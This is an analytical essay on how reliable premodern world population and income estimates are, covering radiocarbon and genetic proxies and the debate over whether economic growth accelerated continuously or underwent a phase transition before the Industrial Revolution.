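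Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six population datasets and found few, if any, that were independent. In their atlas, McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on work from decades earlier, especially a 1948 book on medieval Britain, and based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas. Later researchers borrowed from the atlas. HYDE, a database built for research on land use and climate, matches its estimates almost exactly until the mid-20th century. Newberry still ranks HYDE and the atlas above the other four datasets.

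The table traces the main series to their sources.

| Series | Premodern population | Premodern income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | none |
| De Long | Kremer | inferred from Kremer's population growth |
| Hanson | De Long, with two replacements | De Long |
| Maddison | mostly McEvedy and Jones | his own estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 |
| HYDE | nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones | none |
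| Roodman | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | Maddison, with $400 assumed for 10,000 BCE |

Agreement between these series therefore doesn't independently confirm them. Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but authors who copy and adjust each other's figures will produce similar totals even if those totals are wrong. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world totals match earlier ones largely because they made them match. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, likewise writes that the closeness of the series he compared doesn't show that they are correct, "just that they are the same."

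De Long found one large exception, Blaxter's population estimate for around 5000 BCE, which is eight times as large as the others. If 40 million people were alive then instead of 5 million, growth was about 0.05% a year before 5000 BCE and about 0.006% a year over the next four thousand years. Kremer's figures show almost exactly the reverse. There is no particular reason to believe Blaxter's estimate, but the evidence for an early acceleration depends on its being wrong.

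### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economist Timothy Guinnane examines how the atlas arrived at its numbers and concludes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledge that there were almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages, and nothing to base a calculation on for north-west Africa before the 19th century, but they still give earlier populations for both. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet their estimates start in 400 BCE.

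Premodern population estimates often seem to have been worked backward from a round growth rate. Of the 82 countries with figures for both the year 1 and the year 1000, 35% have a population that exactly doubles. Growth rates were also copied between places considered similar. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800.

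This copying matters for world totals too. If scholars had estimated each country separately, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but when many countries share one guessed growth rate, their errors all go in the same direction. But Guinnane is mainly criticising studies that compare countries, where Kenya counts as much as China. The world total depends far more on a few large populations. Nearly a third of the world's people lived in China in 1200, by the figures Kremer used.

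The atlas also leaves out everything historians have learned since 1978. Maddison included some of the later research, changing 23% of the country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. For example, he doubled the estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled the one for the future United States in 1500. Early 20th-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ranged from 1.2 to 18 million. Decades of further work have only narrowed the range to 1.2 to 6.1 million.

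### Testing a theory on figures that assume one

Where McEvedy and Jones had no population counts, they often estimated how many people a place could support from the kind of economy it had. For Poland before the 14th century, they relied on general ideas about likely population densities. Economists then used these estimates to measure how productive early economies were. Guinnane points out that a test based on them may reflect what McEvedy and Jones believed more than how economies grew.

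His objection weakens one of the better pieces of evidence for the Malthusian part of Kremer's theory, Ashraf and Galor's finding that regions with better technology had denser populations. They took their population figures from the atlas, so if McEvedy and Jones assigned more people to places with more advanced farming, part of that relationship was built into the data. Guinnane also reran Ashraf and Galor's analysis without the countries they had created by splitting up the atlas's larger regions. The relationship remained statistically significant, but its size changed dramatically. So the splitting did not produce the result, but this check can't remove any circularity in the atlas itself.

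Kremer worried about the same problem, and wrote that an "implicit model" in the minds of the people who constructed the data would be more serious than random error. But he thought McEvedy and Jones had a different model from his, in which population rises after a major invention such as farming and then levels off. If they had filled gaps with exponential curves, that would also bias the data against his theory by hiding any acceleration.

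That defence fails for the most important number in the series. Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones on why they put the world's population in the year 1 about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000. They wrote that their figure fits better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted as the best description of population history. A lower number for the year 1 makes estimated growth slower before that date and faster after it. Their belief in a smooth curve therefore shifted the estimate in Kremer's favour.

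### How economists turned population into output

Almost nobody recorded incomes before modern times, so De Long inferred them from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. An extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that this relationship had always held, because in a Malthusian world people with more to eat raise more children. In his tables, a population that barely grows has an income of about $340, so the method amounts to

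income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth (in % a year)

With growth of 0.1% a year, income would be $457. Premodern population growth was nearly always a small fraction of 1%, so the formula could hardly produce anything but a nearly flat line. Newberry concludes from De Long's series and later work in Maddison's tradition that income per person had one turning point, around the Industrial Revolution. That may be true, but the flat stretch in De Long's series follows from his method.

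The method also counts population errors twice. If the figure for the year 1 is too low, estimated population growth after that date is too high, and the formula then overestimates income per person as well.

Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when economies were escaping Malthusian conditions applies to earlier millennia. De Long's formula also did not predict Maddison's later estimates well. Maddison has average income falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 in 1500. De Long has it rising from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000 and $512 in 1500. Maddison's own early figures are uncertain, so this comparison doesn't settle whose estimates are closer to the truth.

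De Long also published a series based on Maddison's earlier approach. It holds income in Asia and Africa constant from 1500 to 1820 and lets it grow by 0.1% or 0.2% a year in Latin America and Europe. For the years before 1500, De Long kept income per person constant everywhere, near subsistence. Output therefore grows exactly as fast as population until 1500, and fitting a curve to output for those centuries just repeats the fit to the population figures.

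In his preferred series, De Long multiplied the growth in income per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to account for new kinds of goods. About three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and he thought standard measures missed most of the benefit. He called the choice of factor "somewhat arbitrary". World output rises 59-fold between 1800 and 2000 without this adjustment and 234-fold with it. Roodman left it out because goods also became better and more varied before 1800, and nobody can say by how much. Applying the correction only after 1800 makes the break with the past look sharper than it was.

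Newer series have not replaced these estimates. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised his figures for individual countries, but Roodman found no new world totals in its updates and kept Maddison's 2010 estimates as his base. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, combines recent statistics from bodies such as the World Bank with the Maddison Project's 2023 database and the same 2010 estimates.

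HYDE gives a rough margin of error for each date, based partly on its compilers' judgement. For world population, the margin is 1% either way in 2000, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and nearly 100% in 10,000 BCE. Applying the year 1 margin to Kremer's estimate of 170 million gives a range of about 43 million to 298 million.

### Why the year 1 matters so much

Christiano's comparison of growth over long periods depends mostly on the population in the year 1, as two versions of his calculation show. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, over the previous 10,000 years it would have multiplied by

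5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

If the world's population had grown as fast before the year 1 as in the centuries after it, reaching 170 million in the year 1 would imply only 13,000 people when farming began. Early population estimates are poor, but not wrong by enough to make that figure plausible, so growth before the year 1 must have been slower.

But suppose population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, because the true number in the year 1 was higher than historians think. The same calculation gives

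2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

Hundredfold growth over 10,000 years is quite plausible, so a constant growth rate could roughly account for the whole period, with no acceleration until after 1500.

Kremer's figures lie between these two cases, with 2.5-fold growth from the year 1 to 1500. With his numbers for 10,000 BCE and 1500, growth would have been equally fast before and after the year 1 if 231 million people were alive in that year, about a third more than he assumed. If the second period ends in 1700 instead, the required population is 294 million. Both populations are within HYDE's range. So is 43 million, which would make growth between the year 1 and 1500 more than six times as fast as before. The estimates therefore cannot show whether growth accelerated a lot, a little or not at all.

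Christiano accepted that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in those centuries was much slower than a hyperbola would predict. In his view, discarding the data mostly means returning to whatever one believed before seeing them.

### China's records

China's population series is the best candidate for a premodern series that can serve as evidence by itself. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in an earlier compilation from A to D, giving a D to those based only on assumed growth rates. For dates before 1750, he gave grades above C only to figures for China. Christiano also considered China's series the only dataset in Garfinkel's document that one should expect to provide evidence without the others.

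The Chinese figures in Kremer's paper come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, not directly from the censuses. Guinnane cites the historian Kent Deng, who argues that McEvedy and Jones neglected Chinese sources they could have used to reconstruct the population.

Even perfect population counts might not reveal whether growth was accelerating. In Kremer's figures, China's population grew by an average of 0.08% a year from 1200 to 1600, but it shrank by 0.29% a year during the 13th century, falling from 115 million to 86 million after the Mongol conquests. It fell again between 1600 and 1650, from 160 million to 140 million, as the Ming dynasty collapsed. A gradual rise in the underlying growth rate from, say, 0.05% to 0.1% would be very hard to detect among swings of that size. Christiano thought that after averaging over several periods and allowing for noise, the Chinese series looked compatible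 with continuous acceleration. With this much noise, it is probably also compatible with a constant growth rate before 1500.

### Growth after 1500

The evidence that growth rose after 1500 is much stronger. In Kremer's table, world population grew by 18% between 1200 and 1500 and by 112% between 1500 and 1800. Garfinkel, who trusts very little of the earlier data, is fairly confident that growth was far faster in the second period.

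HYDE's margins of error support him, at least over a longer span. The margin for 1500 is about 31%, so the world could have had 556 million people then instead of 425 million. Even so, population would have grown by 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1900. If it had grown that fast since the year 1, the world would have had only 10 million people in that year, less than a quarter of HYDE's lower bound.

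The timing of the acceleration is less certain, even in countries with good records. For England and Wales, the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration. Guinnane compares their growth rates with those in the atlas:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% a year | 0.50% a year |
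| 1650–1700 | 0.26% a year | −0.07% a year |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% a year | 0.26% a year |

Over the full 150 years, both sources give average growth of about 0.23% a year. But growth slows steadily in the atlas, while in the reconstruction it stops after 1650 and then resumes.

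## Physical evidence of early population growth

Researchers can estimate ancient population growth from charcoal, bones and seeds, without relying on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Larger populations light more fires and leave more rubbish, so if archaeologists find twice as many remains from one period as from another, the first period may have had twice as many people. Garfinkel examined several recent datasets of this kind in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and believed that no economist had analysed them before.

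### Counting dated remains

Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. It then decays at a known rate, so the amount left in a piece of charcoal shows roughly how old it is. Archaeologists usually turn many such dates into a population curve by giving each date a probability distribution over calendar years and adding the distributions together. The resulting curve is called a summed probability distribution, and its height represents the size of the population.

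The curve shows only relative changes, and the archaeologist Palmisano warns that such measures are a poor guide to absolute numbers. This matters little for estimating growth rates, which depend only on relative changes, but three other problems can distort those estimates.

One is that old deposits disappear through erosion and decay. Researchers have estimated how fast by comparing traces of volcanic eruptions in sediments with the more complete record in ice cores. The standard correction assumes that

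surviving remains = constant × (age in years + 2,176)^(−1.39)

By this formula, less than one-sixth as many remains survive from a year 10,000 years ago as from a year 1,000 years ago. The formula has the same form as the curve in *Doomsday*, so without a correction, a population that never grew would seem to be growing superexponentially, with a B of about 0.7. A correction that is too weak leaves some of this false acceleration in the data, and one that is too strong removes real acceleration. Rates of loss also vary a good deal from place to place, so a single global formula will be wrong for many regions.

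Calibration is another problem. The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so one measurement can match a wide range of calendar dates, or several separate ranges. When many dates fall on the same part of the calibration curve, the curve's shape can produce a spike in the sum that has nothing to do with population. Carleton argues in *Evaluating Bayesian Radiocarbon-dated Event Count (REC) models* that a single summary curve cannot fully account for this uncertainty, and some statisticians consider adding up the distributions invalid in principle.

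The number of dates also depends on where archaeologists dig and what they choose to date. In one global database, Southern Asia has many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after, which probably reflects researchers' interests. Archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically for periods after prehistory, so a curve can flatten or fall in its last few thousand years even if the population kept growing. The method is therefore least useful for the centuries just before 1500, where the dispute about acceleration is sharpest.

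Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, calls the premise appealing but practical applications "riddled with issues", and finds that many of the statistical issues have no ready-made solution. The curves do agree with at least one independent source of evidence. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared them with skeletons from European cemeteries, where a larger share of young people indicates higher fertility. Both measures rose after farming arrived, and they were significantly correlated.

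### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) estimates that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by an average of 0.041% a year (± 0.003 percentage points) between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. The estimate is based on 7,986 radiocarbon dates, minus 86 with very large measurement errors, and corrects for the loss of older material over time. Without that correction, the rate would have been 0.053%.

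Growth was very uneven. Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a population growing at a constant rate, and the observed curve deviated from the trend more than chance and calibration could explain. About half the time, the population was within a factor of 1.25 of the trend, and 90% of the time it was within a factor of 1.5. Over a century, it could grow or shrink more than ten times as fast as the long-run average.

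Zahid and colleagues then compared this rate with published radiocarbon estimates for North America as a whole, Australia and Europe. All were close to 0.04%, although the Europeans were farming or taking up farming during the period and the people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers. They conclude that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate. They suggest that the global climate or something in human biology regulated it, but can't say how.

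If they are right, both continuous acceleration and the usual step models have a problem. The population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 18-fold in those 7,000 years. Under continuous acceleration, its growth rate should also have risen 18-fold with B = 1, or nearly fivefold with Roodman's 0.55. In the step models, the first big jump in growth comes at the start of farming. Birchenall's three-rate fit has growth of 0.0004% a year before that jump, but this population of foragers grew a hundred times as fast.

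If the population had started and ended at the same levels but followed a strict hyperbola, it would have been less than half as large halfway through as under steady growth. That gap is bigger than nearly all the fluctuations that Zahid and colleagues found. With B = 0.55, the gap would be a factor of about 1.7, which should still be visible, but with B = 0.2 it would be only 1.2, too small to distinguish from the fluctuations. So if the corrections are sound, the curve is evidence against a high B in this region but not against a low one.

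In Kremer's table, world population grows slowly at first, from 4 million to 5 million by 5000 BCE, and this slow start provides much of the premodern evidence for acceleration. If the whole world had instead grown at the rate measured in Wyoming and Colorado, its population would have reached 31 million by then, which is not far from Blaxter's outlying estimate of 40 million.

However, North America had been settled fairly recently and the climate was warming, so its foragers may have been filling up a mostly empty continent, which foragers in Africa or Asia could not do. Zahid and colleagues also end their fit 6,000 years ago because the curve then levels off and later declines. They attribute this to slower growth or migration, and note that the curve for the whole continent does not decline. Still, fitting only the period when growth looks exponential makes a constant rate more likely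 to fit. The European figure seems to come from a curve that begins 10,000 years ago, before farming reached any part of Europe, so it is partly an average of foragers' growth too.

As a further check, they cite a growth rate of 0.043% calculated from HYDE's world population estimates for 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. Those estimates don't use radiocarbon, but they come from the same tradition of guesswork as Kremer's. Agreement on the average rate also doesn't show whether growth sped up within the period.

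Farming could still have caused a temporary burst of growth. Zahid and colleagues calculate that with the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 births would double that rate. Other research suggests that farming raised fertility by about two births per woman. An increase that large would have caused explosive population growth unless deaths soon rose to match it. On this reading, farming raised the number of people the land could support, and long-run growth then returned to its old rate.

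### Short surges and long plateaus

Most of the regional curves Garfinkel examined showed a large, concentrated surge in population, which archaeologists often attributed to the start of intensive farming. In many, population then stayed roughly flat or declined. He found the published curves hard to reproduce, so he relied on the graphs and summary statistics in the original papers and did not fit any models to the series.

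*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* draws on 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there was low until about 8,100 years ago, climbed to a peak 600 years later, and then declined for a thousand years. Further north, EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* reports booms and busts in 10 of 12 European subregions. Some populations fell by 30 to 60%, comparable to Europe's losses from plague in the 14th century. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, the growth rate changed markedly about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

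In Peru, by contrast, *Dates as data revisited* finds sustained growth over roughly the last 12,000 years, with only a few exceptions around 5,000 years ago.

Garfinkel also looked at growth over the few thousand years that contained each surge. The rates were often similar to the estimated world rate between the years 1 and 1500, which is about 0.06% a year in Kremer's table. But Kremer's world population grows 34-fold between 5000 BCE and the year 1, so under continuous acceleration, growth should have become about seven times as fast over that period with B = 0.55, and 34 times as fast with B = 1.

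The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperbolic view because it sets the fastest stretch of a region's history against a world average that includes stagnant and declining regions. But if the surges are real, they show that long before the year 1, premodern societies could grow at 0.06% a year for millennia. Christiano granted that with such surges included, the world population might have doubled about every 2,000 years before the year 1. In that case, growth between the year 1 and 1500 need not have departed from the earlier pattern.

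When Garfinkel published his post, he expected Alex Lintz's work to supersede most of what he had written about these datasets. Lintz, who had worked with him on the project, tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data in his master's thesis. He considered these data much better than Kremer's "guesstimate" figures, and found that larger populations did not seem to grow faster. Growth came in a few jumps separated by long periods of stagnation, with no clear overall pattern until the last few hundred years. China's population, for example, seemed to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming spread.

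Lintz said that he had been ill for much of the time he was writing the thesis, had a part-time job, and rushed the later parts. He thought that the main results held and that mostly minor things needed fixing, but he called the paper "not super well-done" and doubted that he would ever write a proper version. It therefore deserves less weight than a published test would. It also isn't independent of Garfinkel's work, and a decline in the use of radiocarbon dating for later periods could exaggerate the long plateau it found in China.

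### Christiano's objections

Christiano was not persuaded that the surges count against continuous acceleration. He said Garfinkel seemed to conclude that two exponentials fitted each region well, but it was a different pair in each region. The supposed turning points fell at different dates and had different explanations, such as a new technology in one place and a change in climate in another. It is easy to find a jump afterwards if nobody can say in advance when one should occur.

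More recent work confirms that the dates differ widely. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used a global database of radiocarbon dates divided into 17 regions and kept the eight that seemed least affected by uneven research. In each they looked for the main upward shift in population:

| Region | Rise begins (years ago) | Main shift (years ago) |
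|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

These dates shouldn't be taken too literally. Lima and colleagues assumed one break per region and fitted straight lines to the population index itself, not its logarithm. On that scale, steady exponential growth looks flat at first and steep later, so their method would find a shift even though the growth rate is constant. This may be why they date the start of North America's rise to only 5,100 years ago, although Zahid and colleagues found steady growth there from 13,000 years ago.

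Garfinkel answered that the trigger was less varied than Christiano suggested, since the original papers usually pointed to intensive farming, which began at different times in different places. Christiano then asked whether "intensive agriculture" is well defined. Most of the regions already had some farming, and he saw no explanation of why that particular moment should matter. Garfinkel admitted that he didn't know. Archaeologists might be using the term for whatever farming preceded a surge, in which case it wouldn't explain why the surge occurred.

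Christiano also argued that continuous acceleration with enough randomness would produce surges and plateaus. He had fitted curves to several models of random growth, and single runs of these models looked much like the regional series. Two curves joined together also fitted those runs well, although the underlying process never changed. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a jump from the shape of a graph. But it shows only that the radiocarbon curves are compatible with the hyperbolic view, not that they support it. Determining whether they do would require a formal comparison of the two kinds of model on the same series, which neither he nor Garfinkel carried out.

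His most serious doubt was about the dates. He expected that after a careful look he would not trust radiocarbon at all for tracking changes in growth when people were changing how they lived and what they made. Farmers build houses, dig storage pits and stay in one place for years. If a farming village leaves more datable rubbish per person than a forager camp, the curve will surge when people settle down, even if their numbers stay the same. That false surge would come when the theory of a farming revolution predicts a real one. The cemetery evidence from Europe helps because people's ages at death do not depend on how much rubbish they left, but it exists for only some regions.

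Garfinkel conceded much of this. He said that archaeologists accept radiocarbon dates as a measure of population much more widely than genetic data, but that some papers were sceptical and he had not looked deeply into the debate. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were "approximately totally uninformative" for choosing between the two views, and thought the other datasets were probably uninformative.

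Roodman agreed with Christiano on most points but called the radiocarbon material his favourite part of Garfinkel's document. He thought it suggested that farming, like industry, had brought distinct accelerations to different regions.

### Newer global studies

Lima and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether growth in prehistory had the same form as growth during the Industrial Revolution, when the growth rate rose with population. They smoothed each regional curve over 200 years, picked out periods of uninterrupted growth, which lasted 365 years on average, and compared the growth rate with population in 30-year steps. In nearly all of these periods, among foragers as well as farmers, the growth rate first rose as population grew and then fell. Lima and colleagues attribute the rise to cooperation and innovation, and the fall to competition for resources.

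The method makes this pattern almost inevitable, so the link between more people and faster growth is weaker support for Kremer than it first appears. A period of uninterrupted growth begins when the growth rate rises above zero and ends when it drops back to zero, so the rate has to rise and then fall in between. Smoothing over 200 years also turns any sudden jump into a gradual one. If the Industrial Revolution was one more wave of this kind, as Lima and colleagues propose in an analysis they describe as exploratory, the natural forecast is that growth will fade, as the S-curve model predicts.

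Other recent studies describe a similar pattern of waves and setbacks. *A model of long-term population growth* summarizes three decades of research showing roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among both farmers and foragers. Recessions interrupted this growth, and some populations fluctuated around a constant size for centuries or even a few millennia. *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024) links repeated waves of growth to changes in land use that produced more carbohydrates. These changes also left populations vulnerable to large recessions, because the damage to resources appeared only after a delay. According to the Max Planck Society's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations*, a team led by Philip Riris found that frequent downturns helped populations withstand later ones and keep their long-term growth rate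 constant. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, note that researchers still don't know whether early farming itself tended to cause busts or whether the busts depended on other factors.

*Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* finds that from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, population growth went through cycles lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents, often in step with one another and with the sun's activity. If these cycles are real, regional ups and downs would not cancel out in the world total, and climate, rather than the number of people having ideas, would explain part of the variation in growth. But solar activity also affects how much carbon-14 forms in the atmosphere, and therefore the calibration of every date,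 so calibration errors could produce worldwide cycles that match the sun's activity. Such errors are a less likely explanation in Europe, where settlement data support the cycle.

The newer studies make Garfinkel's description of surges and plateaus look more typical than it did in 2020. None of them reports a growth rate that kept rising from the start of farming. However, most were designed to answer other questions, and they share a method and many of the same dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

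### Why genes are a poor guide

Garfinkel also used estimates based on the genetic diversity of living people. Geneticists calculate an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would have the diversity they observe. For humans it is often around 10,000, like the genetic estimate Hanson used.

Effective population size can be far below the actual number of people, mainly because small generations affect it much more than large ones. Over several generations, it is roughly the harmonic mean of their sizes. If a population has a million breeding members for nine generations and a thousand for one, the arithmetic mean is about 900,000, but the effective size is about 9,900.

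Effective population size can even fall while the actual population grows. A commenter on Garfinkel's post gave the example of a tribe that uses better farming to wipe out and replace a distant neighbour. The total population may grow quickly, but the effective size falls because much of the genetic diversity is lost. Studies of ancient DNA suggest that such replacements happened often.

Garfinkel replied that the commenter was most likely right and that these datasets probably couldn't reveal trends in absolute population. He had hoped that growth in effective population size might at least roughly track growth in actual numbers, and recalled that some of the genetic papers presented their results that way. Zahid and colleagues give another reason to set the genetic data aside, noting that genetic studies have reached contradictory conclusions about whether farming sped up population growth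 at all.

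## Historians' accounts and comparisons between regions

Estimates of premodern growth rates from charcoal, bones and genes are very uncertain, but one of Kremer's tests doesn't depend on them. If larger populations have more ideas, then among peoples who lost contact with each other thousands of years ago, the largest group should have developed the most advanced technology.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

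Around 10,000 BCE the polar ice caps melted and the sea flooded several land bridges. This almost ended contact between the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. He assumes that all five regions began with similar technology and the same population density, so larger regions started with more people. He then compares the regions in about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

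| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas ranked second to the Old World, and the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even some of the mainland's tools, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four other regions' technology ranking would match their population ranking one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island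 included.

Those odds assume that nothing else varies with size, but larger landmasses also tend to have more wild species that people can domesticate, a factor Ashraf and Galor used to explain why some regions began farming early. With only five cases, we can't separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of more useful plants. Population density also fits the pattern less clearly than technology does, because Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert, which is fair, but he doesn't adjust the other regions for land quality.

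Tasmania's small population may also have made it harder to keep existing skills. Its people once made bone tools but later lost the ability. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the island's population (about 4,000 in the 18th century) had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. Even if he is right that a few thousand people can struggle to keep old skills, that is weak evidence that 400 million people invent faster than 200 million.

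Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves, using what he calls "heroic assumptions". He took the strictly hyperbolic equation and set its one constant to match the Old World's actual density in 1500. The equation gives densities of about 0.03 for Tasmania and Australia, which is roughly right, and 0.056 for the Americas, which is less than a sixth of the actual figure. His estimate for the Americas improves to about 0.2 if he starts with 10 million people worldwide instead of 4 million and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

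The constant is a bigger problem than the Americas. It implies annual growth of 3.35% for every billion people, more than six times Kremer's estimate from world population history. At that rate, the Old World's population of 407 million would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity about 73 years later. In Kremer's table, world population was growing by about 0.2% a year. The fit is also extremely sensitive to the constant, since lowering it by 1% cuts the Old World's predicted density in 1500 from 4.85 to 1.9. Kremer acknowledges that the constant is too high and attributes this partly to ignoring random shocks and the spread of ideas between regions.

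Even if the number of inventors explains the ranking, the ranking isn't evidence of acceleration. At the same density, a larger region has more inventors, so in Kremer's model its technology improves faster whatever the value of B. If B were zero, each region would grow at a constant rate, with larger regions growing faster, and the order in 1500 would be the same. The comparison therefore supports the link from people to ideas, which Ashraf and Galor's evidence left untested, but not the claim that growth rates rose over time.

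Kremer adds that Britain fell behind Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE. Immigrants from the continent brought farming about 1,500 years later, and others brought metalworking around 2300 BCE. Britain had long been back in contact with the rest of the world by the 18th century, when the Industrial Revolution started there.

### Allen on wages, Mokyr on knowledge

In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel explained why he favoured a phase transition. His first reason is that the leading economic historians he has read describe one. He relies mostly on Robert Allen and Joel Mokyr.

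Allen argues that as trade networks expanded in the early modern period, English textile manufacturing boomed and wages became unusually high. England also had large, accessible coal deposits, and people were already burning coal in place of wood. In his account, inventions that replaced labour with machinery and fuel were therefore profitable in England but would have lost money elsewhere.

Suppose a machine costs 100 coins a year to buy and run, and saves 50 days of work. At a wage of 3 coins a day it saves 150 coins, so people will build it. At 1 coin a day it saves only 50, so it isn't worth building, no matter how skilled the local engineers are. Cheap coal lowers the cost of running the machine. Once machines raise output per worker, wages rise further, which makes the next labour-saving invention worth developing too. Labour is usually very cheap in a Malthusian economy, so this cycle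 has trouble starting.

The blog post *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* by pseudoerasmus (2016) stresses that high wages are only the most distinctive part of Allen's explanation. The early inventions were fairly simple, so it is puzzling that nobody had made them before. The theory is appealing partly because it offers an answer, which is that nobody had a reason to want them. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* describes this as an explanation based on the demand for innovation, whereas Mokyr emphasises the supply.

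Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. A craftsman with only practical knowledge has to find each improvement by trial and error, and runs into dead ends. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), this began to change in the 16th and 17th centuries, when scientists started to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. Science and practice then improved each other, as with the steam engine. Earlier inventions such as the water mill and the printing press had each transformed an industry, but progress slowed afterward.

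The early machines don't fit Mokyr's theory very well. Econlib cites the spinning jenny, a breakthrough by James Hargreaves, a tinkerer who used no broader scientific principles. Mokyr concedes, in a passage quoted by Littlefair, that there were few purely science-driven inventions in the 18th century. His theory seems better at explaining why growth continued after 1800 than why it began. Allen's is better at explaining the beginning, so they could easily both be right.

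Neither theory rules out a long acceleration before 1700. Mokyr's feedback between kinds of knowledge could have operated very slowly for millennia. In that case, the Industrial Revolution was when people first noticed it, and his account would differ from Kremer's mostly in emphasis. Mokyr himself thinks there was a change in kind, which he calls a phase transition. He bases this on the history of inventions and institutions, since nobody has measured how strong the feedback was in, say, 1200.

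Historians also agree less than Garfinkel's summary suggests, and he says he isn't widely read in the area. Kremer claimed the opposite in 1993, writing that many economic historians stressed continuity and that most development economists rejected the idea of a takeoff. According to Naudé, the only consensus is that many factors had to come together at the right time and place. He also cites Cambridge University research on occupations in England and Wales, which found that the main shift from farming to manufacturing happened between 1600 and 1700, well before the steam engine mattered.

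An early shift fits Allen's account, in which trade and manufacturing grew first. It also helps answer Christiano's objection that many separate causes, each changing in its own time, should produce gradual change. In Allen's account, the causes are connected. Trade raises wages and draws people into manufacturing, and manufacturing work encourages literacy. Where workers are educated, labour is expensive and coal is cheap, people have both the means and the motive to build engines. Christiano replied that if growth had already accelerated a great deal before the supposed tipping point, he mostly wants to understand and forecast that earlier acceleration.

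### Why Britain and not China

China had about thirty times as many people as Britain in the 18th century and was similarly advanced, yet historians usually say it made negligible technological progress at the time. Garfinkel sees this as a difficulty for the view that population drove the Industrial Revolution.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict Kremer's theory, which treats everyone in contact as a single pool of inventors and doesn't predict which country will industrialise first. The economist Daron Acemoglu considers this a weakness. He argues that if scale caused modern growth, it should explain where and when that growth began, and that existing models of this kind don't.

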